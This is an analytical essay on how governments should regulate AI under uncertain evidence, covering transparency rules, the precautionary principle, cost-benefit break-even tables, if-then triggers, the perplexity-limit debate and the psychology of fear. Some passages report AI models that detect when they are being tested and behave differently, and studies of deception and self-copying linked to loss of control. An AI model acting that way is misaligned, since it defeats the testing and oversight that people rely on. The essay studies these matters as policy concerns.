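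All 15 of their regulatory goals are of this less burdensome kind, and none depends on which AI risk turns out to be real. Governments would set up institutes to study risks and test systems. Developers would register their most advanced systems, including those they never release, and document what each is for, how much computing power they use, how they keep systems secure and how they would shut one down. They would assess the risks themselves, pay an independent party to do the same, and monitor what happens after release. The public would see redacted versions of these records, regulators would see them in full, and a court could compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Under such rules, Microsoft would probably have had to explain what went wrong with Bing Chat.

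Many of the goals concern paperwork because companies currently have a reason to avoid it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer who reports a design flaw by email may be creating evidence that an opponent could later use in court. A company that looks for dangers and writes them down can therefore end up worse off than one that never looked. If every developer has to keep the records, a company can no longer protect itself by writing nothing down, and a careless risk assessment becomes a liability.

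By the paper's count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully or partly adopted 14 of the 15 goals and the United Kingdom had adopted one. None of the seven jurisdictions in the paper allowed courts to compare developers' records.

One complaint is that the rules would be a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. This is a better answer for those three than for a small company. Governments could exempt small developers by applying the rules only above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues accept that these thresholds are a crude measure of danger, but find them tolerable when a mistake only causes extra paperwork. Another complaint is that the information might lead to stricter laws. They answer that evidence is meant to inform lawmakers,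 and that the information would lead to stricter laws only if it persuaded them.

Under the proposal, records help only if a regulator has the staff to understand them and the power to act on them, and neither answer addresses this limit. If a severe harm could arrive before the regulator has both, a government has to decide whether to restrict AI on incomplete evidence. The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to define when it should.

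### The precautionary principle and the charge of paralysis

The most widely quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It provides that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is a weak form of the principle, because it does not oblige a government to take any particular step and covers only measures worth their cost.

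Strong forms of the precautionary principle go much further. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and activists issued the Wingspread Declaration, which dropped the restriction to serious or irreversible damage and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. A European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop the activity.

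Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepted weak forms of the precautionary principle as sensible, since people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. He rejected the strong form because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. In one of his examples, a proposal to cut the legal limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five lives and a little over a hundred, or roughly $2 million to $40 million per life. A strong precautionary rule seems to require the lower limit. But the cost had already forced some water companies to close, and their customers then dug private wells with even more arsenic in them. Because of that risk, the same rule also forbids the lower limit. Sunstein found many similar cases. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from unsafe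 drugs but deprives them of good ones, and a ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

His objection applies to AI. A ban on advanced systems might prevent a disaster, but it could also bring the losses that Hyden expected from Sanders's bill. If every serious possibility were decisive, there could be decisive reasons both for and against the ban.

The legal scholar Noah Sachs defends the strong form in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He argues that moving the burden of proof makes firms research the risks of their products before anyone is harmed, without requiring them to eliminate all risk. This is an advantage, and it is close to what Casper and colleagues want, but the effect depends largely on what a firm has to prove. A drug company can test one drug for one disease, but the developer of a general-purpose AI system might never be able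 to show that all of its possible uses are safe, and a rule that required this would amount to a ban.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, offers a more complete reply to Sunstein. He argues that governments should avoid any decision method that scientific uncertainty can bring to a halt. Within that constraint, they choose a rule to suit each problem, specifying how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution follows. One such rule might be that if some scientific evidence links an activity to irreversible harm, people should replace it with an alternative where feasible.

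The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule used to justify it does not also recommend against it, and efficient if it is the cheapest of the consistent options. Suppose, for example, that the rule is to act whenever science shows a plausible route to catastrophe. Climate change qualifies because many millions of people could suffer severely. A carbon tax might reduce the world's economic output by 1–3.5% by 2050, but Steel does not regard that as catastrophic, so the rule supports the tax without also opposing it and does not lead to paralysis. He doubts that the principle could justify a preemptive war such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq if every version that recommended the war also recommended against it.

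Steel's tests favour some AI policies over others. Requiring developers to register their systems or report incidents easily passes the consistency test, because it is hard to imagine such requirements causing a catastrophe. A permanent national ban is less certain to pass. In a review of Steel's book, the philosopher Neil Manson complained that Steel never explains what makes an outcome "catastrophic". Whether someone concludes that an American ban passes, for example, depends on whether they think China leading in AI would be a catastrophe or an ordinary economic loss. Steel has shown that precaution can be coherent, but people still have to agree on which outcomes are bad enough to count.

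Manson also objected that Steel's scheme counts the same caution more than once. Scientists would judge a technology by cautious standards, and regulators would then apply a cautious rule to the scientists' report. A regulator can reduce this problem by asking researchers for their best estimate and then openly adding any margin of safety.

### Three reasons why AI may be a poor case for waiting

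Waiting is sometimes the right choice, because evidence improves and a bad rule can be hard to remove. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. People who think waiting is the worse mistake for AI usually argue that the harm could be irreversible, that AI is changing quickly, and that the companies control the evidence. Each argument depends on conditions that may hold for one AI risk but not another.

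An invented example shows why reversibility matters. Suppose a harm would cost $200 billion and has a 2% chance of happening this year, and a temporary rule costing $1 billion would halve that chance. The rule is worth having because it saves an expected $2 billion. If people could repair nine tenths of the damage afterwards at little cost, the expected saving would fall to $0.2 billion and it would be better to wait. The case against waiting also requires that the harm arrive without smaller, survivable accidents that would have given warning, and that the rule be easier to undo than the harm. Extinction is irreversible, while biased hiring software can be corrected, though it can do lasting damage to the people it rejects.

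Loss of control could meet the first of these conditions, and it is also hard to test for safely. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as deception and self-copying. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. They also noted that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. Proof may therefore never be available without unacceptable risk, and a government that insists on it has in effect decided never to act. Uuk and colleagues recommended only sustained investment in testing, and told regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

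One argument against waiting is that AI develops faster than researchers can study it. Uuk and colleagues published their review in October 2026, but it covers only systems available up to the middle of 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with less than ten minutes a year earlier. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. The *California Report* argues that society cannot wait as long to act on AI as it did on seat belts, which Volvo introduced in their modern form in 1959 and the US government made compulsory in new cars in 1968.

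The speed of AI development is a reason not to wait for proof only if new systems differ from old ones in ways that affect the harm. A finding that a model cannot copy itself may not hold for the next release, whereas research on why people fall for fraudulent messages should stay useful for years. The proposed rule must also stay useful for longer than the research. A duty to report incidents probably would, but a detailed technical standard could be obsolete by the time it took effect.

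Company control of the evidence matters if developers know something important that outsiders cannot discover, have reasons to withhold it, and would reveal it if the law required them to. The *California Report* provides some support for this. It cites a 2024 transparency index on which major developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society. But companies have also volunteered worrying results. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. And police and victims hold much of the evidence on many current harms, such as fraud.

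*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies tell regulators voluntarily, using 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. The researchers could count only the sources that people cited, so the study does not show whether companies withheld test results. A regulator that wants those results will probably have to require them.

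## The case for matching each measure to the evidence

A law that makes AI companies hand over their test results costs little, and a legislature can repeal it if it proves useless. A ban on training new models would cost far more and could do damage that outlasts the ban. People who hold the third position would therefore adopt cheap, reversible measures on modest evidence but require stronger evidence for costly measures with lasting effects. They also favour early measures that produce the evidence needed for later decisions.

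This is their answer to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described, in which acting early and waiting can both go wrong. The dilemma is worst for a government that thinks it must choose once between regulating AI and leaving it alone. A government that can take small steps now and larger ones later has less to lose from a mistake in either direction.

### Rules that produce evidence

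Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors set out this position in *Science* in July 2025. In a Stanford HAI interview about the paper, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that governments avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He agreed with Casper and colleagues that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation.

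He also pointed out that different fields accept different kinds of evidence. Health officials may want randomized trials, while economic officials act on forecasts. Nobody can run a randomized trial of an AI catastrophe, so a government that required one would never act against the risk. Acting on forecasts is more practical, but people who forecast AI catastrophes lack the long, checkable record that economic forecasters have.

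Bommasani and his co-authors want companies to disclose how they reduce risks and to let outsiders test models before release. The testers would publish their conditions, such as how much time and access they had. These details help readers judge a clean result, since two days of testing with limited access could easily miss a danger that three months with full access would reveal. Bommasani and his co-authors also want legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith, because a company's terms of service may otherwise allow it to ban them.

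The *California Report* recommended similar measures, including third-party assessments, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. This agreement adds only limited support for these measures, because the three experts who led the California work, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-wrote the *Science* paper. Agreement from Casper and colleagues means more, because they criticized the slogan of evidence-based policy and still recommended many of the same rules.

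### When a measure is worth its cost

A simple formula shows why a cheap measure needs less evidence. A measure pays when

probability × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost.

The probability is the chance that the harm happens if nobody acts. A measure is worth having when this probability is above the break-even probability, which is the measure's cost divided by the loss and by the share of the loss it would prevent.

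In a hypothetical example, a harm would cost $2 trillion if it happened in the next ten years, and there are two possible measures against it. The first, a duty to report serious incidents, would cost $100 million over the decade and prevent 1% of the expected loss, because some developers would learn of a flaw in time to fix their own systems. The second, a one-year pause in developing the most advanced models, would cost $200 billion in delayed products and research and prevent half of the expected loss, because researchers would use the year to improve safeguards.

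With amounts in billions of dollars, the reporting duty breaks even at 0.1 ÷ (2,000 × 0.01), or 0.5%, and the pause at 200 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5), or 20%. The table also shows the results for a loss ten times larger and for a less effective pause.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even if the loss is $2 trillion | Break-even if the loss is $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $0.1 billion | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
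| One-year pause | $200 billion | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| One-year pause that works less well | $200 billion | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Suppose one adviser puts the probability at 1% and another at 15%. If the loss is $2 trillion, both should support the reporting duty and oppose the pause, even though they disagree about the danger. If the loss is $20 trillion, both should still support the reporting duty, but the second adviser should now support the pause too.

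The share of the harm that a pause would prevent can matter as much as the probability of the harm. If developers abroad carry on during the pause and it prevents only 10% of a $2 trillion loss, it would no more than break even, even if the loss were certain to happen. Bessent's argument about China is about this share, so supporters of a pause do not answer it by describing the danger more vividly.

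### What it is worth to wait for a study

A measure that passes the break-even test today may still be worth delaying, because better evidence could prevent an expensive mistake. Suppose a permanent safety rule would cost a total of $20 billion. There is a 30% chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule saves $200 billion. Otherwise it saves nothing. The expected net benefit of adopting it now is 0.3 × 200 − 20, or $40 billion.

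Now suppose a $1 billion study would settle the question within a year. A government that waits for it will adopt the rule only if the danger is real. The expected net benefit of waiting is 0.3 × (200 − 20) − 1, or $53 billion. Waiting is better by $13 billion because it has a 70% chance of saving the country from spending $20 billion on a false alarm.

The calculation assumes that the harm cannot occur during the year. If a real danger instead has a 40% chance of causing irreparable damage before the study ends, waiting is worth only 0.3 × 0.6 × 180 − 1, or $31.4 billion, and acting now is better. The two choices are equally good when that chance is about 24%. If people could repair the first year's damage cheaply, waiting would probably still be better.

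The government could also adopt the rule for one year while the study runs, and then keep or drop it. Suppose the rule costs $2 billion if the government drops it after a year. The expected net benefit is 0.3 × 180 − 0.7 × 2 − 1, or $51.6 billion. An early strike does not reduce this benefit because the rule is already in force.

| Choice | Net benefit if no harm can come during the study | Net benefit if a real danger has a 40% chance of striking first |
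|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Wait for the study | $53 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Temporary rule during the study | $51.6 billion | $51.6 billion |

The temporary rule is slightly worse than waiting when there is no hurry, and much better when the risk is urgent. But it has this advantage only if the government would actually drop it. Companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep the rule because it burdens new competitors, and an agency may want to keep it to avoid losing staff.

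Real studies also rarely settle a question. A study is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision, and many studies have no such result. In the earlier example, both advisers' probabilities were above the break-even point for the reporting duty. A study that moved both to 5% would have left them above that point, so the decision would have stayed the same.

### Naming the finding in advance

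Triggers let people agree now on what to do if the evidence changes. Holden Karnofsky described a version for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay release or even development if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get that help from it. By then, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had adopted similar voluntary policies.

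The approach appeals to people who disagree about timing. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability is decades away should expect the promise to be a very light burden for decades, while someone who expects it next year gets protection next year. Bommasani and his co-authors made this argument for government policy and noted that if-then rules are already common in fields such as disaster planning. Residents of a town can agree to evacuate when the river reaches a marked height, for example, even if they disagree about the forecast.

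Matching measures to evidence works only if each measure has a specific trigger. The trigger should state the finding, who tests for it and how often, which measure follows, and what would end that measure. If the trigger is vague, sceptics and supporters can both claim that events have proved them right. Once they have agreed on a specific one, sceptics cannot demand more proof after a test meets it, and supporters cannot impose the measure early because the news is frightening.

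### Amodei's argument for going beyond transparency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the evidence had become strong enough for stricter rules. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might itself misbehave dangerously. It was much less clear what form these risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws could easily have required the wrong things. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the effort while some of the largest risks were left out.

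Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including California's SB 53 in 2025. These laws required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents, and lawmakers could use what they learned to write better-targeted rules later. Amodei now thought "the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He wrote that it showed the most advanced systems posed very real risks to cybersecurity.

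He proposed treating such models somewhat like aircraft. Independent testers would examine models above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. He suggested even stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

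This is close to the third position, which starts with light rules and adds heavier ones as the evidence improves. But the evidence does not support all four parts equally. Amodei described the cyber risk as present, while he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". This difference matters more for the power to block a release than for compulsory testing, which would show whether he is right. Tying the power to block a release to a test result helps, as long as the test measures the danger and somebody has decided beforehand what counts as failing.

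In his June essay, Amodei did not name a finding that would justify the stricter measures. By September he was calling for companies to slow down. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that by December he wanted federal law to include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. New evidence may well have justified each change. But because he had not said in June what finding would justify them, outsiders cannot easily tell how much the changes reflected new evidence rather than a shift in his judgement.

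### Perplexity as a trigger

That autumn, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a much more precise trigger, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large collection of writing and code. The model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it always gives the correct next token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

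Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted companies to agree on a limit, set by perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss of OpenAI's models had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which they began to solve open problems in mathematics, and he expected further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.7. Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

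Such a measure is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will come next. It may also be better than a limit on total computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who argued that much recent progress came from using computing power more efficiently. A company can make that kind of progress without reaching such a limit.

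On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the figures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that a third model, o3, has roughly the same loss as GPT-4o and scores 149. In the most telling of Kaplan's comparisons, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. A falling limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

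Kaplan's second objection was that the measure is easy to game. With almost no effort, a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, gave an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that had a plausible technical reason for changing its training method.

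Last, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. 凤凰网科技 reported that Anthropic had evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises had contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, companies could obey the limit and still increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

Comparing companies is also difficult, because each measures loss on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.62, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.7. A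 neutral body could solve this by testing every model on the same text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

Kaplan's figures make a strong case against using loss alone, although outsiders cannot check Anthropic's private index. The case is weaker against Pachocki's proposal to base limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would track loss alongside the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues thought even a simple perplexity limit would be better than none, because it would slow development and companies could improve it later. But they warned that developers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force, so progress could jump if a company broke the limit or the industry relaxed it.

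Computing thresholds can miss their target in the same way. California's SB 53 applies its rules for the most advanced models only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In December Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each used less than that in a single training run (reported by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The law also counts later training, so his figures are not enough to identify exactly which models it misses. But they show that a model can be among the best in the world without being among those that took the most computing power to train. Amodei's June proposal also relied on a computing threshold to decide which models need testing.

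### Triggers that come too late

A test of the dangerous ability itself avoids some of these problems, but it gives less warning. Suppose a regulator tests models every six months and needs a year to put a safeguard in place, while models take nine months to go from the first warning sign to the dangerous ability. The safeguard will arrive three to nine months after the dangerous ability does, depending on how soon the next test follows the warning sign.

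The regulator could set the trigger at an earlier sign, which would produce more false alarms, or prepare the safeguard in advance, which costs money even if the danger never appears. Preparation is often the better choice because it restricts no one until a test result meets the trigger. Neither remedy helps if nobody thought to test for the danger. They also fail if a model recognizes the test and behaves differently, which Bengio and colleagues found to be a growing problem.

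People who favour precaution therefore have good reason to doubt a policy that relies only on triggers. Amodei described their difficulty as the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Triggers work best against dangers that grow through visible stages, as automated hacking has, and work poorly against any that could go from harmless to uncontrollable between two tests.

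### Losses large enough to justify anything

Sceptics have the opposite worry, that someone can justify almost any measure by making the loss large enough. If the harm is human extinction and each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion. The $200 billion pause that prevents half of it then breaks even at a probability of 1 in 20,000. Including future generations in the loss can make the break-even probability arbitrarily low. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a risk of 1 in 20,000 from one of 1 in 2 million, so a calculation that depends on that difference justifies the measure by fear, even though it uses numbers.

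Sunstein's objection to strong precaution applies here too. If a pause would let less careful developers take the lead and so raise the chance of extinction even slightly, the same enormous loss counts against pausing.

It is more useful to publish the break-even probability of extinction and ask what evidence suggests the real probability is higher than to leave extinction out, which would treat the worst outcome as harmless. If a pause breaks even at 20%, that evidence would have to be strong. If it breaks even at 1 in 20,000, the debate should focus on whether the pause would reduce the danger at all and whether a cheaper measure would work as well. Supporters can provide evidence on both points even when nobody can measure the probability of extinction.

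Sceptics can also object that small burdens add up. A hundred reporting duties might each pass the break-even test and still overwhelm a small company, particularly if they all collect the same information. Amodei's experience of safety requirements that consumed effort without reducing much risk supports this concern. Legislators can limit the problem by judging new duties together with existing ones and giving each an expiry date. A duty that had produced no useful information by that date would lapse unless its supporters could justify keeping it.

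## How fear and self-interest affect judgements of risk

Deciding whether a safety measure is worthwhile requires an estimate of how likely the harm is. People who distrust the estimates behind AI policy often say that whoever made them is frightened or has something to gain. Fear and self-interest can distort reassurances as well as warnings, but neither shows by itself that a claim is false.

### Fear and attention to probability

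Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. Other people answered the same question about a chance of losing $20. The table gives each group's median price.

| Outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
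| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the outcome was almost certain, people would pay less to avoid the shock than to avoid losing $20, so they did not seem to think the shock was worse. When the outcome was very unlikely, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents, but people offered 70 times that.

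In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) used this and similar results to argue that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it is and think too little about how likely it is. He thought this "probability neglect" leads the public to demand rules against very unlikely dangers. It can also make people complacent. In a study he cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. That chance adds up to 1% over 40,000 trips.

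Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker results. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. When the question only mentioned cancer, the average amount they would pay was 173% higher for a risk of one in 100,000 than for one in a million. When the question described a gruesome and painful death, it was 81% higher. The difference between the two increases was in the direction he predicted but was not statistically significant. Neither increase came close to matching the tenfold difference in risk, so people may handle small probabilities badly whether or not they are afraid.

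A larger study did not replicate the result of another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, in which 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Of those who imagined a 1% chance of getting their choice, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% of those who imagined getting it for certain. This suggested that emotion has more influence when an outcome is uncertain. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* and found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 47% preferring the kiss when the chance was 1% and 51% when it was certain. They did not retest the experiment on prices for avoiding a shock.

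*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides better support for probability neglect. Forty students in Basel said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as fever or insomnia. They then chose between drugs with different chances of causing these side effects, and between matching gambles in which they could lose the sums they had named. Their choices reversed between the drugs and the matching gambles 46% of the time. They picked the option with the better expected value in 61% of the gambles but only 49% of the drug choices, which is no better than chance.

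Fear may not be the cause even here. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, pointed out that people can easily combine a sum of money with a probability, but a fever or a shock has no number. Calmer language should help if fear is the problem, but if the problem is the missing number, calm people will also neglect probability until someone gives them a way to compare.

These experiments are a good reason not to treat the strength of people's worry as a measure of likelihood. If someone would be equally alarmed by a 10% and a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, their alarm is not evidence for either figure. But the experimenters told participants the probabilities, so the results do not show that frightened people's own estimates are too high. Nobody can tell the public the true probability of an AI catastrophe, and Sunstein accepts that when people cannot assign a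 probability at all, they might do well to focus on the worst case.

### How alarm spreads

People pick up many of their fears from one another. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how belief in a danger can spread through a society with little new evidence. This process, called an availability cascade, depends on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The paper's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that developers built around an abandoned canal where a company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. An availability cascade has roughly five steps, which can overlap.

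1. A striking event gives people a memorable example. After several years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed in 1976, and frightening stories spread of burnt children and black sludge.
2. People who cannot check the danger rely on what others seem to believe, and each new believer makes the claim more convincing to the next person. The residents could not interpret the health department's figures, but they could see that their neighbours were worried.
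3. Some people who have doubts keep quiet to protect their reputations. At Love Canal, those who questioned the alarming studies faced accusations of joining a cover-up.
4. Campaigners keep the example in view. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went from door to door with a petition and later took a child's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. Kuran and Sunstein call such people "availability entrepreneurs". Companies and officials can play the same role, and many of them sincerely believe what they say.
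5. Politicians respond, which brings more attention. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency in 1978. In 1980 newspapers reported a study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, before other scientists had reviewed it. Carter then ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and Congress passed a $1.6 billion law to clean up waste sites.

Scientists later discredited the chromosome study, and follow-up research found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved Love Canal ever posed a significant risk, though this does not prove that it was safe. They chose the case because it illustrated their theory.

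The theory cannot show which popular beliefs are false. Kuran and Sunstein also apply it to the struggle for black civil rights and to campaigns against smoking, and they note that a cascade can overcome apathy about a real problem. A cascade can also hide a real problem. If a powerful columnist mocks a worry, people who share it may pretend to be calm, which makes the danger look smaller than it is.

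A cascade makes widespread agreement weaker evidence. Suppose five engineers inspect a system, and each is three times as likely to report a fault when there is one as when there isn't. Five independent reports multiply the odds of a fault by 3⁵, or 243, but if four of the engineers only repeat the first one's report, the odds just triple. In September 2026, Musk, Altman and Hassabis agreed with Amodei in less than nine hours, too little time to check his argument thoroughly. But each runs a company that does its own research, so they may have already reached the same view from separate evidence.

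In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen called the theory the most important idea he had come across in 20 years. He introduced it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. The same process could also make investors overconfident, since they watch one another closely and may not want to be the only doubter.

### The case for listening to fear

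Fear can correct a tendency to ignore danger. People who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Sunstein argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that reminding people of real disasters makes them much more likely to protect themselves, so vivid examples can correct neglect as well as cause overreaction. He is defending fear as a motive to act, and that motive is useful only if there are other reasons to think the danger is real.

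In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology can harm people who do not yet exist, and that nobody fears for them by instinct. He concluded that people have a duty to imagine such harm and let it move them. He thought this "heuristics of fear" could reveal what people value, because they often recognize what matters to them only when they picture losing it. He would give more weight to a prediction of doom than to one of bliss when humanity's survival is at stake.

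Jonas's argument is a moral one, and he did not claim that frightening predictions usually come true. It works best as advice on what to investigate. Someone who imagines losing control of AI may realize how much they value being able to correct society's mistakes, which a calculation of economic losses could easily leave out. As a rule for making decisions, it faces Sunstein's objection to strong precaution, because each option may come with a frightening prediction.

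Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on who chose it, who benefits and who would suffer. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people notice these things, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. She accepts that emotions can mislead, and wants people to examine them critically instead of keeping them out of the debate.

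Love Canal supports part of her argument. When officials proposed to move only pregnant women and children under two, other residents asked why their health mattered less. The question was fair whether or not they were right about the chemicals, because it was about how the state was treating them. Sunstein agrees that people reasonably care about whether a risk is voluntary and fairly shared, but he doubts that these concerns explain most disagreements between the public and experts. He thinks probability neglect is a large part of the reason.

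People may be indignant that a few AI companies are taking a risk on everyone's behalf. This is a good reason to give the public a say, but it does not help establish whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%.

### The charge that companies profit from alarm

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have a new strategy of talking about enormous future dangers, whereas cigarette makers asked for more research. Like earlier critics, he argues that this distracts from present harms and makes the companies look indispensable. His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and then praised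 the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

One would expect these events whether the executives wanted to avoid regulation or feared the technology but were unwilling to stop alone. If the warnings were meant to keep regulators away, they did not fully succeed, because the final AI Act imposed duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Commission's original 2021 proposal had not covered.

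Kayser-Bril thinks that alarm helps companies escape rules. David Sacks made almost the opposite accusation in October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Both could be right, since alarm could help companies escape one law and help Anthropic obtain another.

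One way to test Sacks's claim is to look at which companies a law burdens. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to driving out start-ups. It could still help Anthropic against large rivals if it required them to adopt procedures that Anthropic already had.

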